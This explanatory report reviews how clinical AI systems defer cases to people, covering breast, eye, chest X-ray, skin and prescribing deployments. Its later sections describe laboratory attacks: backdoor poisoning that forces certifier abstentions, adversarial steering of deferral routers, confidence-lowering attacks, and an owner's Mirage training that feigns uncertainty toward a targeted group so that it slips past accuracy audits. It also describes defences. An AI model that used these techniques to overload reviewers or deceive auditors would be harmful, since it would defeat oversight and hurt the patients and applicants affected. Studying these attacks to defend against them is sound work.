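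MASAI's cut-off also mainly determined the workload. If each score covers about a tenth of exams, using two readers only for exams that score 10 saves about 45% of reads, while using two for scores of 8 to 10 saves about 35%. Balta and colleagues tested the second option on stored exams, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reports that workload fell by 32.6% and no screen-detected cancers were missed. MASAI's choice saves more reads, but the trial did not compare the two options, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found more cancers among exams that scored 8 or 9.

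ScreenTrustCAD aimed for a 2% gain in confirmed cancers, and an outcome like this is harder to predict from old data. Dembrower and colleagues chose a threshold score of 53.4 using 6,625 stored exams from two Stockholm hospitals, including the study hospital, and kept it unchanged. The actual gain was 4%, although they give it as 6% when discussing the calibration. Exceeding the target was welcome, but a threshold that flags more cancers than planned will usually flag more healthy women too. Dembrower and colleagues conclude that programmes may need to recalibrate the threshold repeatedly during use, and note that there is no standard procedure for detecting when an AI system's performance has drifted.

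None of the three studies assigned women to different thresholds. Comparisons between thresholds come from stored records. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, for example, tested every cut-off from 1 to 9. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* compares 11 ways of combining AI scores with radiologists on 122,969 Norwegian exams. In a more recent Norwegian test described by Yao and Chae, a triage strategy reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found by screening. A reduction of more than 50% is possible only if many exams have no human reader, so this strategy goes well beyond anything tested in MASAI.

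Researchers could use existing data from ScreenTrustCAD to estimate the effect of a higher threshold, by removing the exams that scored just above 53.4 and counting the discussions avoided and the cancers missed. They can't do the same for a lower threshold, because exams that scored below 53.4 and that neither radiologist flagged received no further examination. PRAIM's data are better suited to testing different cut-offs for the normal tag, because radiologists read every exam, although the tag may have influenced their readings.

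### EDITH

A British trial now under way, EDITH, will compare two uses of AI with standard double reading at the same screening centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will use one AI product, assigned at random, and all three of these arrangements:

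- Standard screening, with two human readers.
- AI as the second reader, after a person has read the exam.
- AI triage before anyone reads the exam, with one human reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high. Exams with a very high score always go to arbitration.

The researchers will assign whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to an arrangement. They will test whether each AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and whether it causes no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. Under the Norwegian time allowances, two more recalls would take two hours, while removing one read from each of 1,000 exams would save nearly 17 hours. An arrangement that just met the recall limit would still save a good deal of time, unless arbitration also increased sharply.

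EDITH will measure arbitration directly, along with the numbers of reads and assessments. It will also examine how readers' behaviour varies with the AI threshold, batch length and reading time, which could fill some of the gaps left by the experiments on reviewers. But the registry entry does not describe random assignment to different thresholds. If thresholds differ only between products or centres, their effects will be hard to separate from those of the software, equipment and staff. At least one person will read every exam, so EDITH won't test the effects of leaving exams unread either.

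The trial started much later than its sponsors planned. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI products would be in use from that April. The trial got ethics approval in November 2025, and its first site, in Cambridgeshire, had started by 23 November 2026, according to a Xinhua report by Zhang Jiawei (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment had begun.

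Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028. The final analysis will include interval cancers, so it must wait until women have had their next screening round or more than three years of follow-up. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

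## Systems in routine use that turn cases over to people

In the breast-screening studies, at least one radiologist read every exam. Some clinics in other fields already give patients software results that no clinician has checked, and refer only the cases the software can't handle to people. Diabetic eye screening has the best record of what happens after the software defers. When that software abstains, it is usually because the photograph is too poor to read, so the deferral rate depends on the camera, the lighting and the patient's eyes as much as on the model.

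### Thai eye clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google brought its screening software there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. The software could in principle return a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the software.

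The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain quality. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study, reports that the model rejected more than a fifth of images in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

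A rejection rate of this size was predictable from Thailand's own records. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* covers 19,408 photographs from the national screening programme in 2015 and 2017, and about 21% of them were unreadable by the standard of a panel of eye specialists. Poor photographs therefore probably caused many of the rejections. With a more lenient quality threshold, the model would have graded some photographs that specialists could not read.

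The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If a fifth of them needed an appointment because of an unreadable image, each of the 200 specialists would have 2,700 such appointments a year, on top of those for patients in whom the software found disease. An eye examination also takes longer than looking at a photograph, so the software could have reduced the number of cases specialists handled and still increased their hours.

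A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), later tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, while regional retina specialists reading the same images detected 84.8%, with nearly the same specificity. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure includes referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how much work the abstentions created.

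As a safety measure, the specialists read every image, so the study could not show that the software saved them time. A commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), called such savings "implied but unproven". It also warned that patients the software refers may find no specialist available to treat them.

### The same software in India

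By 2025, deep learning software for detecting diabetic retinopathy had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites, one per patient. Three ophthalmologists graded each image. Staff had taken up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if none was good enough. Even so, the software classified 20.9% of the images as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists.

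The clinics referred anyone with an unreadable image of either eye. In the sample, the software rejected 947 images and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674, so unreadable images may well have led to more referrals than retinopathy did. The software rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients, possibly because cataracts and small pupils become more common with age.

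The software has separate thresholds for image quality and disease. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality threshold strictly to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. If the software rejected only as many images as the ophthalmologists did, it would reject about 77 fewer per 1,000. It would then have to diagnose those images, and its accuracy on them is unknown because the published sensitivity and specificity cover only readable images.

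The consequences of an abstention depended on where the patient was. At the large hospitals, an ophthalmologist examined everyone anyway, so an unreadable image added no visit. At the smaller vision centres, an ophthalmologist reviewed cases remotely. The diabetes clinics offered only photographs and software, so a patient with an unreadable image had to go elsewhere. A hospital group that applies one quality threshold everywhere will therefore create very different amounts of work at different sites.

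Brant and colleagues also checked for missed disease in the sample's 146 images with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. The software underrated the severity of four but referred all 146 cases. This is good evidence, although a true miss rate of about 2% could produce the same result. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 such patients, so a 2% miss rate would mean it had missed roughly 450 more. They also excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Several of the researchers work for Google or its sister company Verily. Even so, most products do not get repeated random checks of routine cases, and Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first on this scale for an approved eye AI.

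### An autonomous American system

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reviewing the image. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore and, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office take two photographs of each eye. The approval study, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, treats immediate feedback on image quality as a requirement for such a system because the staff are not eye specialists.

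IDx-DR could grade 96.1% of patients in its approval study, as quoted in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Two later field studies, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* and *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, found that it abstained much more often.

| Study | Patients | Photographs the software could not analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Approval study | 900 | 3.9% |
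| *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* | 875 | 26.1% |
| *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* | 1,716 | 25.5% |

In the largest study, another 7.8% of patients lacked a complete set of photographs, so a third of all patients got no result. A clinic that had planned from the approval study would have expected about 39 patients per 1,000 to get no result, but at the rate in this study it would have had 333.

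The smaller field study examined the causes. Trained assistants photographed patients without widening their pupils and got no image from 10.5% of them. When a cataract obscured the view, the software could not analyse about 60% of patients. Small pupils also caused many failures, and with one make of camera, 40% of patients had no image. Of 16 patients with known swelling at the centre of the left retina, a sight-threatening complication of diabetes, half had no image. This group is small, but the finding suggests that people with disease may be more likely to leave without a result, so a clinic can't assume that patients without one are probably healthy.

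The larger study also tested a second product, RetCAD, on the same 1,716 patients. RetCAD gave a score to everyone with a photograph and attached a quality warning for 120 people, whereas IDx-DR rejected the images of 438. The deferral rate depends partly on whether a product withholds doubtful results or shows them with a warning. RetCAD's approach may save less work than it appears to, because staff must decide what to do with scores that the software has marked as unreliable.

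Human readers disagree about image quality too. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that the share of images rejected ranged from 3% to 27% across readers in one American programme. Referring patients with unreadable images is often worthwhile, since the paper cites evidence that half of them have a significant eye problem. The Thai nurses who saw no disease in rejected images may still have been right about many of them. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 61.6% of 3,567 people with unreadable images had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% had unreadable images again. Clearing them all would have been unsafe, but photographing them again would have spared most of them a specialist's examination.

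#### When referred patients do not attend

The randomised trial *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* provides a rare comparison group. All 81 young people assigned to an AI eye exam during a diabetes appointment completed it. Of the 83 whom the clinic instead referred to an eye-care provider, only 22% had an exam within six months. The AI detected abnormalities in 25 patients, 16 of whom then saw a specialist.

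Most of this advantage comes from finishing the exam during the visit. When the system abstains, the patient has to arrange a visit somewhere else, much as the control group did. Older patients, whose images fail most often, therefore stand to gain less than the participants in this trial, who were aged 8 to 21.

*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients attended after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% after delayed human grading. If half of the people with unreadable images did not attend, a programme with a 20% abstention rate would leave about 100 of every 1,000 patients without a diagnosis. These patients would not appear in the programme's error rate or the specialists' backlog.

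Most research can't show how often these systems turn cases over to people. A review of attendance after AI eye screening, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, found that the studies it covered lacked data on unreadable images. It also cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies excluded such images from their reported results. Anyone using published accuracy figures to estimate a programme's workload should first check which patients those figures cover.

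### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received the first European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays without human review. Britain does not allow this gate-keeper arrangement. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that British radiation rules require a human to sign off every report, although an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

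Estimates of how much work such software could remove vary widely. In the studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, it cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays, with an average of 42.3%. The review gives 54.8%, from a study of more than half a million real cases, as a realistic expectation for a general population, which would leave radiologists to read the other 45.2%.

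The share of X-rays the software clears at a hospital depends mainly on how many are normal. According to the British paper, when developers set the threshold to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, the software recognised 28% to 67% of normal ones. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, examined 522 X-rays requested by family doctors and outpatient clinics at an NHS trust, of which 87.7% were normal. With that mix, the software would clear 25% to 59% of all X-rays. In the earlier dataset, where only 29% were normal, it would clear 8% to 19%.

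The hospital with more disease would also have more misses. The software in the reviewed studies detected 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average. At that rate, it would wrongly clear about 3 in every 1,000 X-rays with the NHS trust's mix and about 16 in every 1,000 with the other. Radiologists miss abnormalities too. Their sensitivity in the review ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on experience and the type of disease, so the software might miss fewer abnormalities than the person it replaces. But researchers do not agree on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. One study's definition includes only images with no findings, while another's might also include minor, harmless changes, so both the share cleared and the number of misses depend on the definition.

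Clearing 54.8% of X-rays would save only about 46% of radiologists' reading time, because normal X-rays are quicker to read. This estimate uses the reading speeds measured without AI results in the chest X-ray study described earlier.

Some of that saving has to go to safety checks. Besides a random audit of cleared cases, the British paper suggests leaving some normal X-rays on radiologists' lists so that they keep a sense of what normal looks like. If a tenth of the cleared X-rays went back to radiologists, the share removed would fall from 54.8% to 49.3%. Patients in Britain could also opt out under data-protection law. In a survey the paper cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI, so opt-outs could add substantially to radiologists' work.

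Vendors are closely involved in the research. Five of the seven people who wrote the NHS evaluation worked for Qure.ai, which makes the software. The evaluation used stored X-rays, so its results did not affect any patient's care. It can help a trust estimate how many X-rays are normal and how often the software is right about them, but it doesn't show how doctors would react to a report that no radiologist had written.

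### Skin lesions in NHS cancer pathways

Some NHS hospitals use an AI product called DERM for patients whom family doctors have urgently referred for possible skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying device, and the software returns a suspected diagnosis. Patients with harmless lesions can be discharged, while a dermatologist remotely reviews the images of other patients' lesions.

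England and Wales have a strong reason to want software that can safely discharge some patients without a dermatologist's review. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* reports more than 500,000 urgent referrals in Britain in 2019/20, of which 6.5% led to a skin cancer diagnosis, and about a quarter of consultant dermatologist posts were unfilled. Of 500,000 people referred, about 467,500 would not have cancer, and each additional 10% of them whom software could safely discharge would spare dermatologists about 47,000 reviews. About 32,500 would have cancer, so missing one in a thousand would mean sending home 32 or 33 of them.

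*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) evaluated DERM on pathways with 1,150 confirmed cancerous lesions, including 249 melanomas. The newer version of the software referred every cancer and had better specificity than the older one. No patient whom either version had discharged came back with the same lesion and a diagnosis of cancer. This is reassuring, but it depends on patients returning to the service, so it could miss a slow-growing cancer that the patient has not noticed or one that another hospital diagnosed.

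Four lesions were found to be cancer only when the patients came to one of the pathways a second time. DERM had discharged none of them. At the first visit, it had sent two for review by a dermatologist, and the other two were of a type that the pathway excluded from its assessment. Only one of the four patients returned within six months, so some of the cancers may have developed or changed in the meantime. These cases still show why a safety record for automated discharges is incomplete without one for deferred cases, since the service can miss cancers even if the software wrongly discharges none.

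### Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 sets the amount of human review differently. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments, such as creams, to adults without an office visit. It chooses from preapproved treatments based on facial photographs and structured medical information, and doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

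The number of patients treated determines how closely doctors check the prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For a further stage of 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
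3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The physicians' workload is easy to plan, at least in the first two stages, because it doesn't depend on how confident the model is. But the early patients get the most review even if their cases are simple, and a difficult case late in the pilot may get none. A confidence threshold would send doctors the difficult cases throughout. In the later stages, cases are also no longer deferred to doctors, because the patient already has the prescription when the doctor reviews it. For a mild skin treatment, stopping it a day later will usually be good enough. That delay would be much harder to accept for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

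Clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases, according to Nolla. At 96% agreement, a physician would disagree with about four prescriptions in the first stage and could correct them in time. In the second stage, about 20 patients would already have received a treatment the reviewer would not have chosen. Many of those disagreements may be harmless, since doctors often differ over acne treatment.

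The first two stages are too small to rule out rare harm. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a serious problem, the first 100 patients would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, and 600 patients about a 45% chance. The random sampling in the third stage helps estimate how often the AI is wrong, but it is a poor way to catch individual errors. With a 10% sample, a reviewer would see about one such case for every 10,000 prescriptions. Adding the system's least confident decisions to the sample would help if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

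#### The earlier renewal pilot

Utah had already started a pilot in January 2026 with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains. Counting by drug class is sensible because a good record with blood-pressure pills is weak evidence about diabetes drugs. If reviewers found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals of a class, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%.

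About three months into Doctronic's pilot in Utah, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so the pilot had not yet relieved clinicians of the decisions it was meant to automate. The Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the cases where its AI and clinicians disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. An outside team found potential vulnerabilities when users tried to misuse the system.

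Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state in April to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed its letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen objected to staged review itself. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholars' concern that human review becomes occasional after the early cases. A fixed schedule has this weakness if only the number of patients triggers the next stage. The state could instead set a maximum error rate for each reduction in review, and restore full review if the error rate in the weekly sample exceeded it.

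As described, neither pilot has a comparison group of patients who see a doctor in the usual way. Utah can learn how often physicians disagree with the AI, but it would need such a group to learn whether patients get treatment sooner or do better. The Office wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of the renewal pilot's benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

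## Laboratory attacks that make a model abstain

The eye-screening software usually abstained because the photograph was poor, but someone can also cause abstentions on purpose. Changes to an image that are too small to see can sharply alter a neural network's output. Researchers have studied such changes for more than a decade, mostly as a way to produce wrong answers. Fewer have studied attacks meant to make the model abstain, so that the case goes to a person. No clinicians took part in the experiments described here, which all used stored data, and any "experts" were simulated or were other models.

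### Why standard tests miss forced abstentions

Abstaining is a good defence against an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis, because a person then looks at the case. Researchers who give a classifier a reject option therefore usually count rejecting any altered image as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this ignores the consequences of rejection, which in practice often denies someone a service or requires a person to step in.

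CCAT trains a model to lose confidence on altered images, then rejects any image for which confidence falls below a threshold. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it rejected fewer than 2% of ordinary test images. It also scored 75.5% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range. An image counted towards that score if CCAT classified the original correctly and no alteration led to an accepted wrong answer. CCAT looks fairly safe by this score, which is the usual one, but changing each pixel by up to 2% of the brightness range was enough to make it reject 99.3% of the images.

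### Hidden triggers planted during training

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, were the first to attack a system through its abstentions in this way. They studied models that run with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no alteration up to a given size could change the model's answer. If the proof fails, the model abstains and the case goes to a fallback, which may be a person. When it is, each forced abstention takes about a thousand times as long as an automatic decision, because a person needs at least seconds and a model needs milliseconds.

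The attack plants a backdoor. The model behaves normally unless an image carries a particular small mark, the trigger, in which case the proof usually fails. Lorenz and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One controls the training, as a dishonest supplier might, and the other can only slip examples into the data that the victim trains on. Both must also be able to put the mark on images once the system is in use.

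The table shows the second, weaker attacker's results on MNIST, with poisoned examples equal to 1% of the training data. The certifier allowed for changes of up to 2% of the brightness range in each pixel.

| How the victim trained the model | Unmarked images certified | Marked images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Training on altered images | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Training for provable robustness | 97.2% | 33.8% |

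The model in the last row would abstain on 28 of 1,000 unmarked images, and on 662 if the same images were marked. A buyer would have had little chance of noticing the poisoning, because on unmarked digits the poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones and the share they could certify fell by at most six percentage points.

The abstract says 1% poisoning lowered certified robustness by up to 95 points, but in the detailed results the 95-point drop comes from a model whose training the attacker controlled. That model still labelled 98.6% of marked images correctly, but the certifier could not certify any of them at the largest alteration size. Poisoning alone lowered the certified share by up to 77 points in the main experiment and by about 85 in a separate test of different amounts of poison. In that test, half as much poison lowered the share by nearly as much.

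Poisoning failed to force abstentions in one setting, but the outcome was arguably worse. When the victim trained for provable robustness against the largest alterations, the certifier, which checks only that an answer is stable, still approved 93.6% of marked images. Most of those approved answers must have been wrong, because the five models trained for provable robustness labeled only 8.8% of marked images correctly on average.

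The attack also worked on photographs of German traffic signs, where the certified share for the most robust model fell from 83.0% to 40.8%. But certification works less well on larger networks. At the same alteration size, the certifier could certify a bigger traffic-sign model on only 20% of unmarked signs and 10% of marked ones. A system that abstains on four-fifths of its ordinary cases can overwhelm its reviewers even without an attack.

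Lorenz and colleagues tried three defences designed for backdoors that cause wrong answers:

- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, against 90.8% for unmarked ones.
- **Neural Cleanse** looks for a small change that pushes every image towards the same label. It found nothing suspicious, because this backdoor doesn't favour any label.
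- **Trojan network detection** looks for unusually strong responses to a reconstructed trigger. It failed for much the same reason.

They advise building a fallback that can handle the system's whole load, and they would like guarantees on how often anyone can force a model to abstain. If the fallback is a radiologist, keeping enough capacity for the whole load would cancel the saving that justified buying the software.

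None of the data was medical, and the clinical systems described earlier defer based on a confidence score or image quality, not a failed proof. The attack may still be relevant to them because, as Lorenz and colleagues explain, the poisoned examples leave the model uncertain about marked images. This could also push its confidence below an ordinary threshold, though they didn't test that.

### Steering cases in learning to defer

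A learning-to-defer system with several reviewers decides whether to defer each case and who gets it, so an attacker can try to steer cases to a particular person. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the router, the part of a two-stage system that assigns cases, in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. Their untargeted attack alters an input so that the router makes a poor assignment. Their targeted attack alters it so that the case goes to an expert the attacker has picked, such as a partner who is paid per case.

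The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Three simulated experts were each right 94% of the time on their own categories and guessed on the rest. The third had only five categories, and the attacker knew this. The alterations affected only the router, so whoever received a case answered as if the image were unaltered. The table also shows SARD, the researchers' defence.

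| Attack | Accuracy with the usual router | Accuracy with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steer to the model (61.0% accurate alone) | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Steer to expert 1 (53.9% alone) | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steer to expert 2 (45.1% alone) | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steer to expert 3 (5.8% alone) | 13.4% | 64.8% |

When the attacker steered images to the model, expert 1 or expert 2 under the usual router, accuracy nearly matched that of the chosen target working alone. The attacker must therefore have redirected almost every image in those tests. Steering to the weakest expert worked a little less well.

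Accuracy is a poor measure of reviewer overload. If an attack sent every case to one reviewer who was as accurate as the whole system, accuracy would not fall. Montreuil and colleagues name expert overload as a danger, but they measured only the quality of the answers. Their CIFAR-100 test set no penalty for consulting an expert and no limit on how many cases an expert could take.

SARD trains the router so that small changes to an input barely move its scores. For each possible destination, training searches for the alteration that would move the scores most and penalizes the movement it finds. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, this lowers accuracy by 5.8 points, or 58 more errors per 1,000. Because of this loss, SARD makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of inputs are altered by the untargeted attack, or more than about 10% by the attack that steers inputs to the weakest expert.

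SARD lost much less accuracy on unaltered data in two other tests. In predicting Californian house prices, it was as accurate as the usual router on unaltered data and hardly worse under attack. In finding objects in photographs, it scored 43.9 on unaltered images, compared with 44.4 for the usual router, but under the untargeted attack it scored 39.0 and the usual router 9.7. Because the loss of accuracy varies between tasks, it has to be measured on the task the system will be used for.

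These attackers can alter each input and calculate how the router will respond, which in practice means having a copy of the router. The untargeted attack also uses the correct answer and the answers the model and experts would give.

#### Systems trained jointly

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to jointly trained systems, in which an altered image can corrupt both the diagnosis and the choice of who makes it. The paper includes the only test on medical images among these studies, which used DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images in seven diagnostic classes. The three experts were simulated. Each was right 85% of the time on three of the classes and guessed on the others.

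| Images | Attack | Usual method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (DermaMNIST) | None | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| | Untargeted | 30.8% | 71.1% |
| | Targeted | 27.1% | 80.7% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | None | 82.7% | 75.6% |
| | Untargeted | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| | Targeted | 19.8% | 68.7% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points on the skin images and 7.1 points on the everyday objects in CIFAR-10. By the same calculation as before, it reduces total errors once about 4% of skin images, or about 22% of CIFAR-10 images, carry the untargeted attack.

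Each targeted attack aimed for a randomly chosen outcome. For the skin images, the ten possible outcomes were seven diagnoses and three experts, so only about three attacks in ten would have aimed to force a deferral. The results show that a skin classifier with a deferral option is easy to disrupt, but they don't measure how many extra cases an attacker could send to people.

The robust method also needs much more computing, because training searches for a separate alteration for every possible outcome. With ten outcomes and ten search steps for each, one pass through the data would take about 100 times as long as in ordinary training. This would be expensive for a large hospital group with dozens of named reviewers.

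### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can make a model abstain without changing its answer. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack on a classifier's confidence. Without changing any labels, the attack lowers the model's confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, so the system rejects good answers and accepts bad ones.

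The invented scans from the start of the report show how the first half of such an attack would look to a hospital. At a threshold of 0.90, the model decides 750 of 1,000 scans, makes 21 errors and sends 250 scans to a reviewer. Suppose an attacker lowers the model's confidence below the threshold on 200 of the scans it decides correctly. The reviewer now gets 450 scans. The model still makes 21 errors on the scans it decides, so its selective risk rises from 2.8% to 3.8%, although the model reads scans as well as before. An audit that checked only the model's labels would still find 80 errors in 1,000 scans. The rise in the deferral rate would be the clearest sign of a problem.

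Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker needs to know the correct answer for each input, which few people would know for a hospital's patients. Some of the 2024 paper's researchers had earlier described an attacker who raises or lowers the model's uncertainty on every input. This attacker needs to be able to alter inputs and predict how the model's confidence will respond, but doesn't need the correct answers. Their hypothetical example is a hospital that orders unnecessary further analyses because the software repeatedly flags the clinical data as insufficient.

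Other attacks fall between these two. Ledda and colleagues describe one, by Obadinma and others, that gives each input a random confidence target. It does less damage, but the resulting scores look more natural and so are harder to spot.

To compare models against all such attackers at once, Ledda and colleagues propose measuring the "uncertainty span", the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach by altering an input within a set limit. They argue that adversarial training, which trains a model to label altered images correctly, also narrows this span. They support this with theory and tests of publicly available robust models on everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If this holds for clinical models, an existing defence could give developers some protection against forced abstentions.

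However, a narrower span does not guarantee fewer forced abstentions. Ledda and colleagues report that adversarial training also makes a model less confident on ordinary inputs. Suppose a standard model gives a typical scan a confidence of 0.98 and an attacker can lower it by 0.20, while a robust model gives the same scan 0.85 and the attacker can lower it by only 0.10. If the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.80 respectively, the attacker can send both scans to a reviewer. The risk of forced abstention depends on how far an attacker can move the score relative to how far typical cases are from the threshold. A hospital could compare the models by counting how many extra cases each defers under attack.

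### False uncertainty created by the model's owner

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack by the institution running the model, which was the victim in the attacks described so far. Its example is a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to be uncertain about these applicants, then sends them to a slow, demanding review that many abandon. Regulators see few refusals and a system that appears cautious.

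An attack called Mirage lowers a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its answers correct. It requires full control of training, which the model's owner has, and doesn't alter anyone's data when the system is in use. None of the datasets used to demonstrate it was medical.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy for the group before and after | Overall calibration error before and after |
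|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict age from a face | White men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7%, 17.3% |
| Predict loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9%, 2.9% |
| Predict income over $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1%, 2.3% |
| Classify photographs into 20 types | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 6.6%, 18.2% |

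An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the manipulation, because accuracy hardly changed for the targeted group or overall. It is visible in the model's calibration. In the age task, Mirage pushed the model's confidence for white men towards about 22%, although about 62% of its answers for them were correct.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a check based on this gap. An auditor collects reference cases with known answers, sorts them by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy at each level. If any gap exceeds an agreed limit, the model fails the check. This can distinguish a targeted group from one that is harder to classify. The Indian eye software rejected far more images from older patients, for example, but that alone would not suggest manipulation, because a model should be less confident about a group it classifies less accurately.

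The owner could cheat by running a different model for the auditor or by inventing the scores. Confidential Guardian, the full system, prevents this with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The owner proves that the scores came from the model it has committed to and that the calibration is within the limit, while keeping the model secret. Proving only that the model ran correctly would not be enough, because Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that an owner can always build a network with false uncertainty already inside it.

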